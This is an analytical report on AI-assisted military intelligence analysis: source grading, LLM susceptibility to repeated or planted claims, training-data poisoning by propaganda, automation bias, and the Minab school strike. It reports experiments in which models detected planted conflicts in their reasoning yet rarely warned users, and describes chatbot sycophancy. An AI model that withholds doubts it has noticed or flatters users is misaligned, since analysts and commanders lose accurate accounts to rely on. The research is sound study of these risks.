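Deleting exact duplicates would solve only part of the problem. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrased repetition can override what a model learned in training, and that redundant documents can outweigh more varied evidence. Documents near the start of the prompt also had a lasting influence on the answer. The paper cites earlier research in which models' confidence scores failed to reflect contradictions among the retrieved documents. An analyst could therefore see a high score for an answer drawn from reports that contradict each other.

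The size of the repetition effect is uncertain. People rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found only one earlier study that tested for it directly in a language model. That 2023 study used a single OpenAI model, since retired, and the 2026 paper describes the effect as dependent on the model. Schuster and colleagues used open models from before 2026 and made them answer without writing out their reasoning first, so their 30-point figure may not hold for every assistant.

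### What instructions and training change

General advice to a model has little effect. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any outlet, the preferences barely weakened and sometimes grew. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition, which helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking of sources. In the web search test, telling models to check conflicting results with further searches cut the rate at which they adopted false answers from 75 to 70 per cent, with no loss of accuracy when the results were correct. Telling them to compare the results with their own knowledge cut the rate to 68 per cent, but accuracy on correct results fell from 94 to 91 per cent.

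A specific rule worked much better in one experiment. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models a structured record of the evidence, then added a rule for weighing it. Adding the rule increased the effect of source history by 39 and 47 points in the two larger models, but produced no comparable gain in the smallest. This suggests that telling a model how to use a source's record works better than telling it to be careful, though only if the model is large enough to follow the rule.

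Attempts to train models to resist repeated or false claims have had mixed results. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a document appeared twice. Together with an instruction about credibility, this cut the repetition effect from 33 to 7 points when government and social media sources disagreed, although the training included neither type of source. Yang and colleagues tried several standard training methods against false search results, but the method that worked most consistently achieved a reduction of less than five points at best. It seems easier to train models to resist repetition than a single plausible falsehood, perhaps because the prompt shows that a document is repeated but often doesn't show that a claim is false.

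### Doubts and attributions that disappear

Like an extraction program, a summary of a patrol's report can leave out that a claim came from the farmer. It can also leave out the farmer's doubt about the claim. If the farmer only thinks soldiers arrived on Tuesday, but the assistant writes that they did, a commander has no reason to question it.

Across the search and calculation tasks in the web search experiment, only 4.2 per cent of the answers that contained a planted falsehood also warned the user about it. One model, Muse, gave most of the warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5 per cent. The models had often detected a problem but not reported it. In the search task, 63 per cent of the available reasoning summaries from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict, yet none of the matching answers warned the user. The planted statements were false rather than weakly sourced, so the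 figures measure how often answers leave out doubts in general, not how often they leave out a source's name.

A model that relies on another model's output can also repeat its errors. Yang and colleagues had models summarise documents through a second model, which returned five sentences and no source text. When they replaced one main claim in each short summary with a false one, the false claim appeared in the final summary 40 per cent of the time. When the task was to answer questions about a long document, a false claim in the second model's report determined the answer 95 per cent of the time. The first model had nothing else to read, so trusting the report was not irrational, and an assistant that sees only another program's output is in the same position.

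False claims can also spread while keeping their cautious wording. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) studied what happens when models read text that models wrote earlier. Complete false claims became more common, although the text endorsed them less explicitly, and some persisted in hedged or attributed language. An extraction program that stores only the claim discards phrases such as "one account claims", which a reader may notice.

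Citations help, but they can mislead in two ways. A model may write a sentence from what it learned in training and then attach a document that happens to agree, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* explains. The analyst finds the claim in the document and assumes it came from there, when it actually came from unknown text in the training data. A citation can also be accurate but point to a bad source. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that invented and mismatched references are becoming rarer as models improve, and treats untrustworthy sources as the remaining problem. A service can restrict its model to a vetted collection, but no such collection covers every question. For an armed force, a search limited to verified files would exclude anonymous videos and perhaps that morning's news.

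### Deception aimed at open sources

An adversary who knows how retrieval works can write articles that closely match likely questions and publish them many times under respectable-looking names. The Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation, has published millions of pieces of propaganda. An Atlantic Council audit found some of them in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, according to Mark Ginsberg's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (Breaking Defense, 2026). One major open model reproduced such material almost word for word when prompted.

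Staff can block a bad website from a search tool in minutes. Ginsberg argues that if a model has already been trained on the site's articles, the only cure is to retrain it, which developers seldom do. The audit is good evidence that propaganda gets into training data, but weaker evidence of harm, because it doesn't establish how often models repeat the propaganda when asked ordinary questions. Ginsberg also cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a large model. "Compromise" can cover many kinds of fault, so this result doesn't mean that 250 false articles could change a model's account of a war. Ginsberg acknowledges that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems.

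Synthetic images and video affect an earlier step, the collection of evidence. During the 2026 war in Iran, AI-generated video of missiles hitting the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln spread on TikTok within days, according to The Cipher Brief's *When deepfakes become doctrine*. The Tehran Times published what looked like a satellite image of a damaged US radar base in Qatar, but BBC Verify found that someone had made it with Google's AI tools from a genuine satellite picture of another place. An object detector could give such an image a high confidence score because its buildings may look real.

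The Cipher Brief also reports that, during that war, The New York Times identified more than 110 different pro-Iranian deepfakes and the company Cyabra counted over 145 million views of Iranian-linked disinformation in under two weeks. These figures measure the material's reach, but not how many viewers believed it or whether any of it entered a military database.

Fake witnesses are a harder problem than fake pictures. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) warns that one AI system can now run thousands of accounts, each with its own posting history and style. If fifty of them describe trucks leaving the depot, each in different words, a program that looks for copied text will find little to remove, and the models in the repetition experiments would probably treat the posts as strong support. Krohley calls this an existential challenge for open-source intelligence but does not measure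 how far it has distorted military assessments.

Fakes also make true material easier to dismiss. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* describes a 2023 study from University College Cork in which some people wrongly called real footage of the war in Ukraine a deepfake. An intelligence service that responds to fakes by trusting all online video less would make the same mistake on a larger scale.

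Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, described this wider loss of trust at a conference in Honolulu in August 2026. Bradley said simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). Bradley's own staff had played pranks with AI fakes that outsiders probably couldn't have detected. The article also quotes an unnamed US military official who works in counter-intelligence as saying, "Every source of information will become increasingly suspect." That is a forecast, and it would be a poor rule for grading sources if taken literally. Lowering every source's grade by one letter wouldn't show analysts which sources had lost the most reliability.

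### What models can check

Bradley was also enthusiastic about AI. The admiral said that faster collection and analysis had made possible missions that special forces could not have attempted years ago, and credited a shared intelligence picture with helping to rescue a downed F-15 pilot in April. An intelligence official told Defense One that operators now see a picture that combines dozens of data sources, perhaps thousands, and updates every 15 minutes. Analysts could not compare that many sources by hand that often.

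Software can also look for contradictions in fakes. It can compare a satellite image with earlier pictures of the same base, or check whether the shadows fit the stated time. Ginsberg notes that the Pentagon already funds tools to detect fabricated media. Despite the warnings, Krohley wants the military to use AI to find synthetic content and bot networks, because people could not keep up with the volume.

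Language models can detect a flaw in a claim when asked to check it, yet fail to act on it when weighing several sources. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models on claims with impossible statistics. One claim gave a customer retention rate from a sample of 2,400 with a margin of error spanning 0.06 percentage points in total, when it should have spanned about 3.5. When asked to review that claim alone, every model identified the flaw at least 95 per cent of the time. The researchers then placed such claims in a workplace discussion among four sources and asked for a single estimate. Claude Opus 4.5, which had caught the narrow range every time, questioned it in 15 per cent of cases, and in about two-thirds of those it still endorsed the source. Across the models and subjects, impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much influence as valid ones.

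This suggests that a fusion system should have a model check each report separately before another step combines them. But in the separate check, all six models also criticised every valid claim, so a criticism is useful to an analyst only if it names a specific fault that somebody can confirm. Some subjects were also much harder. The best model identified the fault in an impossible statistic from a marketing test only 23 per cent of the time.

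Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical faults to look for while combining the sources. They conclude that this produced blanket scepticism, because trust in valid figures fell too. Their results for GPT-5.4 are more encouraging. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the source under test), the checklist lowered the weight of impossible figures from 0.48 to 0.26, but that of valid figures only from 0.58 to 0.54. The checklist was unrealistic because its writers knew the faults in advance, but staff know some common signs of a fake and could list those.

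Outside confirmation helped the models more than any instruction did. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the disputed fact, all but the two smallest of their 13 models chose the right answer at least 96 per cent of the time, including those that had ignored track records. Krohley likewise wants people on the ground to supply regular, structured observations to the military's AI systems, which for the depot could mean sending someone to look.

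## Do analysts keep track of where information came from?

Even if a system stores and displays every grade, people still have to assign the grades sensibly, interpret them the same way and remember them when they write an assessment. In the 1960s, the US Army began testing how officers grade reports as it prepared to put those reports into a computer. Research on analysts who work with AI tools is much newer, and little of it involves professional analysts.

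### How officers assign grades

Icard's figure of 75 per cent for B2 grades comes from a field study in which the US Army researchers Baker, McKendry and Mace examined all the messages that two divisions filed during seven days of an exercise. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, adds that fewer than half of the reports had any grade. Among those that did, 87 per cent had a letter and digit at the same position on their scales, such as A1, B2 or C3, so officers rated the source and the item differently in only about one graded report in eight.

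A matching pair can be correct. Good sources usually send true reports, and if nothing else bears on a report, the source's reliability is the best available estimate of whether it is true. The exercise may also have had fewer ambiguous or deliberately false messages than a war would, since exercise scenarios of the time rarely included them (Ringel, Baker and colleagues, 1969, *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems*). But the pairs would also match if officers chose the digit by looking at the letter. Research from the 1970s suggests that they do, because evaluators used the source's reliability as a cue to the item's credibility, and not the other way round.

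Ringel and colleagues found that officers left the grades out when they had no standard form and wrote a report on plain paper. The Army's planned computer system would have rejected any message that lacked either grade. That rule would have made officers enter both grades, but they already graded three-quarters of their reports B2 and might just have entered B2 more often.

The Army's researchers also tried to make grading easier with flow charts of yes-or-no questions. The charts improved neither speed nor accuracy, and the researchers concluded that an intelligence officer in the field had no time to use them. In the same line of research, officers on an intelligence course chose a different letter from the school's answer about one time in seven, and a different digit about half the time. The digit is probably harder because the evaluator has to compare the item with everything else on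 file.

Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis for the Canadian defence department, have since proposed a list of questions for evaluators to ask routinely. They have also suggested pooling several people's ratings. The flow charts' failure is a reason to be cautious about the list, although software could now answer some of the questions, such as how often a source has reported before.

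### What readers take a grade to mean

Samet tested 37 Army captains nearing the end of an intelligence course, 21 of whom had already used the grades in their work. They completed most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart. Samet excluded another 12 officers who attended both sessions but gave incoherent answers, so the results describe the more careful members of the class.

In one task, a computer fault had supposedly erased half of each grade, and the captains estimated the probability of each possible missing half. Ten treated the halves as unrelated and gave all six possibilities the same chance. The other 27 expected the halves to match, so they thought a report from a C source was most likely to be a 3. They could expect this and still judge the source and the report separately, since the two ratings do tend to go together. But 24 of the 37 captains said afterwards that they couldn't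 truly judge the two independently, although their field manual required it.

The captains also estimated how likely a reported attack was under each grade. Their estimates varied widely, from 0.40 to 0.80 for both a "fairly reliable" source and a "possibly true" item. They agreed much more on how to rank the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, with an average correlation of 0.89 between any two captains. An officer who passes on a C3 can therefore expect the reader to rank it below a B2, but the reader may have a different idea of how likely it is to be true.

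When a report's two ratings didn't match, credibility affected the captains' estimates more than reliability did. On average, they gave an A5 report a 38 per cent chance of being true, a C3 report 60 per cent, and an E1 report about 75 per cent. A program that simply added the letter to the digit would treat these three grades as equal. Moving down one step on the credibility scale lowered the estimate by about 15 points, compared with 7 for one step on the reliability scale.

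Individual captains gave similar probabilities in both sessions but were less consistent between tasks. In about a third of cases, the report a captain chose as the likelier of two had a grade to which the same captain had given a lower or equal probability.

Samet concluded that the Army should replace the two characters with a single number, the probability that the report is true, partly because a computer could use it directly. Twenty-one of the captains also wanted a single scale. A single number would remove much of the disagreement over what a grade means, but it would also hide the conflict in an A5, which the reader would see only as 0.38. Unlike a confidence score on a modern screen, Samet's number would have reflected everything known about the report, including the source's record.

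More recently, 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) rated combinations of letters and digits on sliders from 0 to 100, without seeing any reports. Only 62 per cent said they were familiar with the two scales. Unlike the captains, the analysts gave the letter and the digit roughly equal weight on most questions. The captains had to predict an attack, which may have directed their attention to the item, whereas the analysts had only the grade to judge.

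The wording of the question could reverse the analysts' preference. They rated E1 slightly above A5 when asked how likely the information was to be accurate, but A5 above E1 when asked how trustworthy it would be. Both questions were about the information, not the source. In a parallel test, 175 members of the public also rated A5 as more trustworthy than E1, but showed no clear preference on accuracy. People may therefore weigh the same grades differently if a display labels its number a "trust score" rather than "accuracy".

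It is less clear whether mismatched grades make people's judgements unstable. In 2023 Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues reported that analysts who rated the same grade twice changed their answers more for mismatches such as A5 than for matches such as A1. However, their scoring method tended to produce smaller errors for extreme ratings, which matched grades such as A1 and E5 attract. When researchers rescored the data with a different formula, the advantage of matched grades disappeared, and slight mismatches such as A3 gave the steadiest answers. The 74 analysts showed the same pattern. The new formula slightly penalises extreme ratings, so it doesn't settle the question either.

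A grade can also change after an analyst has used it, for example when staff discover that an informant has been inventing stories. Two further studies gave analysts new information about the reliability of their sources and checked whether they changed their conclusions. Analysts were less likely to change their conclusions significantly in the study that gave them more material. That study also used a five-point reliability scale instead of a two-way one, so the amount of material may not be the whole explanation. If it is, an analyst who works with dozens of streams would find it hard to correct a judgement that relied on the informant.

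### Remembering a claim without its source

In the experiments on grading, people could see the grade when they made their judgement. In practice, an analyst may read the anonymous account's post about the battalion on Monday and write an assessment on Friday. By then the analyst may remember the claim that the battalion moved but not who made it, or may attribute it to the attaché. Psychologists call this a source-monitoring error. People store much of what they learn without a clear label for its origin and later infer the origin from clues such as how vivid or familiar the memory is. Those clues can mislead, since an item may feel familiar only because the person has seen it several times.

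In an experiment published in 1953, Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland had school students listen to a talk that argued for lenient treatment of young offenders. Some students heard the speaker introduced as a judge, and others as a disreputable member of the public. Immediately afterwards, the students who had heard the "judge" agreed with the talk more. Three weeks later, this difference had largely disappeared, but it returned when the experimenters repeated the introduction before asking for the students' opinions.

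So the students could still use the source once somebody reminded them of it, but they no longer thought of it when they considered the claim. If analysts behave similarly, a source record in the database will protect them only when something brings it to mind. The students were giving opinions on social policy, though, not assessing facts they would have to answer for. Later researchers also had difficulty reproducing one part of the effect, in which the message from the poor source becomes more persuasive over time.

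A fused summary could make such errors more likely, because it presents claims from several sources in one style. A person who reads ten original reports has clues to tell them apart, such as the attaché's dry style or an anonymous account's spelling mistakes. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, makes a related point about text that people write with language models. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, he says that the models' uniform style "washes away signals about who the author is" and removes some of the context a reader needs to evaluate the text. This mechanism is plausible, but Dehghani was describing how models make writing more alike and was not reporting a test of what analysts remember.

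### An AI tool in a military intelligence exercise

The most direct evidence on AI-assisted analysis comes from Germany. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, recruited 30 participants from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies and excluded one for technical reasons. The other 29 were serving soldiers with an average age of about 27. The researchers randomly assigned 14 to use an AI tool called deepCOM and 15 to use the same interface with the AI functions switched off.

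The task concerned the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, which killed at least 86 people. Participants had 50 articles from news sites, including some that publish in French, Russian, Arabic and Persian. About a third of the articles were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest were unrelated. All 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a keyword search could not separate the useful articles from the others.

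The AI group could ask questions in ordinary language and get answers with references to the full articles. The tool also produced short summaries and highlighted times and the names of people, places and organisations. The control group had a keyword search and saw the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary. Everyone had 25 minutes to answer factual and analytical questions, and had to cite at least one article for each answer. They then had five minutes to judge how likely each statement in a series was and how confident they were.

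Seven experienced military analysts did the same task without the AI functions or a time limit, and took 3 hours 49 minutes on average. Nitzl and colleagues used the analysts' answers as the standard.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the questions | 18.2 | 11.5 | 0.007 |
| Average distance from the experts' probability ratings | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.047 |
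| Average distance from the experts' confidence ratings | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The AI group scored more than 50% higher than the control group. Its probability ratings were also closer to the experts', though the evidence for that difference is much weaker. The tool helped most with questions that had short factual answers, such as how many people the gas had injured. The researchers found no significant benefit on three of the seven groups of questions. These called for longer, more argumentative answers, and an analyst has to weigh one source against another to answer them.

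The soldiers with the better answers were no more confident than the others, though with only 14 and 15 people in the groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Nitzl and colleagues describe this as no higher confidence in the sources, but participants rated their confidence in their own judgements, given the quality of the information, which is closer to analytic confidence than to a source grade. Both groups were less confident than the experts, who averaged 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.02 for the participants. The researchers suspect that the soldiers knew they had not had time to read everything.

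The AI search answered two trick questions wrongly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit the question. The first was which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the correct answer was "none". The second was about signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and the articles contained no such signs. Each answer came with a reference, so a user who opened the article could discover the mistake, but a user in a hurry would see only that the answer had a source.

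The summaries pose a different risk, because they can easily omit the part of a sentence that names the speaker. They reduced each paragraph to one sentence, mainly by leaving out parts of the original sentences. The researchers preferred this method because an earlier version that paraphrased added information from the model's training. Omitting the speaker would have mattered a great deal in the Khan Shaykhun case, where the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that Syrian aircraft had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of it. The experiment didn't check whether the summaries kept such attributions or whether readers noticed when one was missing.

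The soldiers nonetheless rated the summaries as the most useful AI function, at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the search and 3.0 for the highlighting of names. Three soldiers stopped relying on the highlighting when they saw it make mistakes, such as labelling people as places. This is encouraging because it suggests that soldiers stop trusting a tool when they can see its errors, but a missing attribution in a summary is much harder to notice.

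### When people defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite other evidence that should prompt doubt. Michael Horowitz and former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries, before the current generation of AI assistants. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and many could then change their answer after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to follow it too readily, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew more. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave them more deferential to AI than before.

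Newer research suggests that chatbots produce a strong form of the same tendency. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls it "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is often wrong. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give the correct answer on some puzzles and a confident wrong answer on others.

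When people consulted the chatbot, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone if it was right and 15 points less accurate if it was wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* puts their accuracy when it was wrong at roughly 31 per cent, which implies about 46 per cent for people working alone. Participants accepted 93 per cent of the chatbot's correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones, as The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports, so their own checking made them only 13 points less likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one. People with access to the chatbot also reported 11.7 per cent higher confidence than those without it, and PsyPost notes that confidence rose even when the advice was wrong.

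Participants in the experiment missed errors that they could have found by working through the puzzle. They didn't know the chatbot was rigged, so the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Defense One's, which is that people rely on AI even when they know it is wrong. The narrower conclusion is arguably closer to the problem in intelligence work, where an analyst rarely knows that a summary is wrong but could often find out by reading the reports behind it.

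The German soldiers didn't become more confident with AI, whereas the people solving puzzles did. The question may explain the difference, because the soldiers had to consider the quality of their information before rating their confidence. They also had to cite an article for each answer and knew they had left many unread. These are explanations after the fact, and the German sample was small. Even so, it would be a mistake to apply the 80 per cent figure directly to analysts. PsyPost reports that people who enjoy thinking hard, or are good at solving unfamiliar problems, were better at resisting wrong answers. Intelligence services presumably recruit many such people. But people with more general trust in technology were more likely to accept wrong answers, and soldiers may well extend extra trust to a system their own headquarters has approved.

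An AI system can also mislead people by agreeing with them, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. In February 2026 researchers at Princeton reported that a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected people much as confirming evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

Bayes' rule shows why this kind of agreement is weak evidence. Suppose an analyst suspects that the battalion has left its depot and asks an assistant for supporting reports. Among thousands of posts, the assistant would probably find three whether or not the battalion had moved. Finding them therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so an estimate of 10 per cent should stay near 10. If the analyst treats them as three independent reports, each with a ratio of 3, the estimate rises to 75 per cent. Every post could be genuine and every citation accurate, because the error comes from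 how the assistant chose the posts. An analyst can't see that by opening the sources one at a time.

### Does AI leave more time for checking sources?

Supporters of these tools can reply that analysts without AI don't check their sources very thoroughly either. The officers in the 1968 exercise left more than half of their reports ungraded, and the Army's researchers blamed lack of time when the flow charts failed. If software finds the relevant reports in seconds, an analyst could use the time saved to find out who wrote them. The German experiment gives this argument some support. The soldiers with AI had to cite an article for every answer, and they produced better answers than the control group in the same 25 minutes. They also rated the tool's potential to speed up analysis at 3.9 out of 5.

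Nitzl and colleagues also infer a time saving from the gap between the participants' 30 minutes and the experts' 3 hours 49 minutes. The comparison doesn't support that inference, because the study also limited the control group to 30 minutes. The researchers measured speed and quality together and did not report how often participants opened an original article or compared two outlets, so better answers may have come from more careful reading or from finding the right paragraph sooner.

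In a war, a force may use the time to strike more targets, as the United States seems to have done in Iran. A former senior military official told Defense One that in any conflict the demand for targets rises after about two weeks, once forces have worked through the list they prepared beforehand. The official thought the urgency of deploying AI might explain why the Pentagon had not introduced ways to keep users' judgement sharp. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was even monitoring the effects. Without monitoring, the Pentagon can't tell whether its analysts check more or fewer sources than before.

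None of these experiments measured whether an AI tool makes analysts lose track of which items somebody had verified. The research on grades involved officers and working analysts, but they had the grades in front of them and used no AI. The German participants were soldiers studying intelligence, and every item they read was a news article, so there was no verified status to lose track of. The seven experts had more experience but worked without the AI functions. The findings on deference come from people identifying aircraft in a survey or solving puzzles, and Kelman and Hovland's students used no software. The results make this kind of failure plausible but do not establish how often it happens.

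Researchers could test fairly simply whether analysts remember where information came from. They could give working analysts a file that mixes checked records with unverified posts, and have half the analysts read the originals and the other half read an AI summary. A few days later, they could show the analysts the main claims and ask which had been verified, by whom and when. Some of the checked records should be out of date and some of the posts true, because an analyst can remember correctly which claims were verified and still be wrong about which are true.

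## What went wrong in the Minab school strike and the false report on a Chinese ship?

Outdated records and unverified claims reportedly misled US forces during the 2026 war in Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A US target database listed the school as a military site. That spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, written with the help of a chatbot, that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Most public information about the causes comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists.

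### How the school stayed in the target database

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school had once shared a compound with a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite pictures from 2013 show them together, but pictures from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Public Iranian business listings found by Reuters also showed a school there, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

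At least one American analyst noticed the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst flagged it in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The New Arab cites a CNN source who gave a slightly different account, in which a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes. Both accounts may describe the same note.

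The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering updates by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Minab was probably not an isolated case, since target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

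Even a low error rate matters when a force uses many old entries at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of correct entries become wrong each year. After seven years, nearly 7 per cent would be wrong, and a list of 1,000 targets drawn from them would contain about 68 mistakes, though many of these might concern empty buildings. An Admiralty grade doesn't include a date, so an entry graded 1 in 2013 would still show a 1 in 2026 unless somebody regraded it.

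The age of the pictures may not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, the fence had already stood for about three years by then, and an analyst who compared the imagery with the 2013 pictures could have seen the change. Albergotti makes a similar point about the final review, where staff who didn't compare current and older pictures would have had little reason to doubt the entry.

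### The warnings before the strike

Later reporting suggests that the people who approved the strike had a reason to doubt it. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by Cohen, cites CNN's sources as saying that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab attributes that explanation to all three of CNN's sources. It adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, and that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

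These accounts and Albergotti's can both be true if commanders saw the warnings but the people who reviewed the pictures did not. Where they conflict, CNN's account deserves more weight because its sources described decisions in this campaign, while much of Albergotti's account reconstructs what "would have" happened under normal practice. Still, CNN's sources were anonymous and openly critical of the command, so their explanation of the commanders' motive calls for more caution than the claim that the warnings existed.

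These accounts also don't give the number of targets that carried a warning. If the platform flagged 900 out of 1,000 targets, the warnings would be little help to a commander in finding the wrong ones, but if it flagged only 30, bypassing the warnings would be much harder to explain.

Another open question is whether anyone requested target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder says it remains unclear whether that included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally recheck a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new satellite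 images. Nobody has publicly established whether they requested that comparison for Minab. Air Force Times says the question of whether a human verified the target is central to the inquiries.

The pace of the first day explains only part of this. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds, which leaves no time for research. But the base was a fixed site, and Albergotti's sources say the US target list took decades to compile. If comparing old and new pictures and searching a public map took half an hour per target, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in ten hours. A real check might take much longer, and the military might not have the analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. He could barely find people for the work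 in 2017, but he saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

### Whether AI contributed

Many critics first suspected AI, partly because the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic over Claude, which Maven used at the time. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people instead. They say planners probably chose the compound in advance from intelligence and satellite images, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the existing human-led process, and an internet search could have revealed the school.

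The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times cites a Washington Post report that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates that day. Both claims are consistent with the explanation that people caused the original error. Analysts could have created the outdated entry years earlier, and software could then have put it on a list or helped plan the strike. But neither outlet establishes that software selected or ranked the school.

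Palantir has denied responsibility for the strike, but Bloomberg's sources say some staff expected Maven to catch stale data. If so, they relied on a check that the software may never have performed, which is a different mistake from believing a wrong output. A commander who believes the system removes outdated entries may assume every remaining target was recently verified. The New Arab doesn't identify the platform with the warnings as Maven, so staff could have had warnings in one program while expecting another to catch the stale data.

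Whether AI would have avoided the error, as Albergotti argues, depends on what the software can read. A program limited to the official database would repeat the outdated entry and miss the analyst's 2019 note. One that also searched public maps and listings might well have found the school. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets against services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

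But another automated warning might not have changed the outcome, because commanders reportedly bypassed the ones they had. Much would depend on its wording. "A public map shows an elementary school here" gives a commander a more specific reason to stop than "this record is seven years old", which could apply to hundreds of targets. Albergotti also warns that automation could produce deadly errors at scale because it increases the number of strikes a force can carry out. If 7 per cent of the entries in a target database are wrong, a force makes about seven mistakes a day when it strikes 100 targets and about 70 when it strikes 1,000.

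### The death toll and the unpublished inquiry

Accounts also differ on how many people died. Cohen and The New Arab both report the Iranian state media toll of 168 children and 14 adults, though The New Arab describes the adults as teachers. In March, Albergotti wrote of more than 150 deaths, which is compatible with the total of 182. The Decoder relays an estimate of 120 children, which conflicts with the figure of 168. Iranian state media had better access to the site than American journalists did, but they also belong to a government that was at war with the United States, and neither fact settles which figure is right.

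The evidence of US responsibility is stronger. According to Cohen's sources, within a week the US military had completed two stages of its strike assessment, which can have up to three, and these indicated that the United States had hit the school. Evidence was also emerging that outdated intelligence was at least partly to blame. The New Arab reports that evidence points to an American Tomahawk missile. President Trump accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible", but suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated. Convincing fakes make such doubts easier to raise, as when some people called real footage from Ukraine a deepfake.

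The third stage of the assessment combines all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) usually carries out this stage, but as of early July the Pentagon had not asked it to. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike, and one said the Pentagon was "in damage control". They also connected the lack of a request to the DIA's assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites about a year earlier, which undermined Trump's claims of success. The Pentagon later fired the agency's director.

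A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. The Pentagon had opened a separate inquiry in March under a general from outside CENTCOM. The official said this inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and had to be independent of any agency that might have had a role in the strike. That is a reasonable argument for not having the DIA lead, since the DIA runs the target database and, according to CNN's earlier reporting, supplied the outdated intelligence. But one of Cohen's sources insisted that the two reviews could have run at the same time, with the DIA's work serving as evidence.

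The findings remain secret, which the argument for independence doesn't explain. The general submitted them to CENTCOM in April, and CENTCOM still had them in July. The official said the delay came from having to examine years of failures involving several layers of potential missteps. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account, while Trump doubted that any report could be conclusive. Cohen's sources also said that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from the service members involved, although commanders still striking Iran could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes.

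### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

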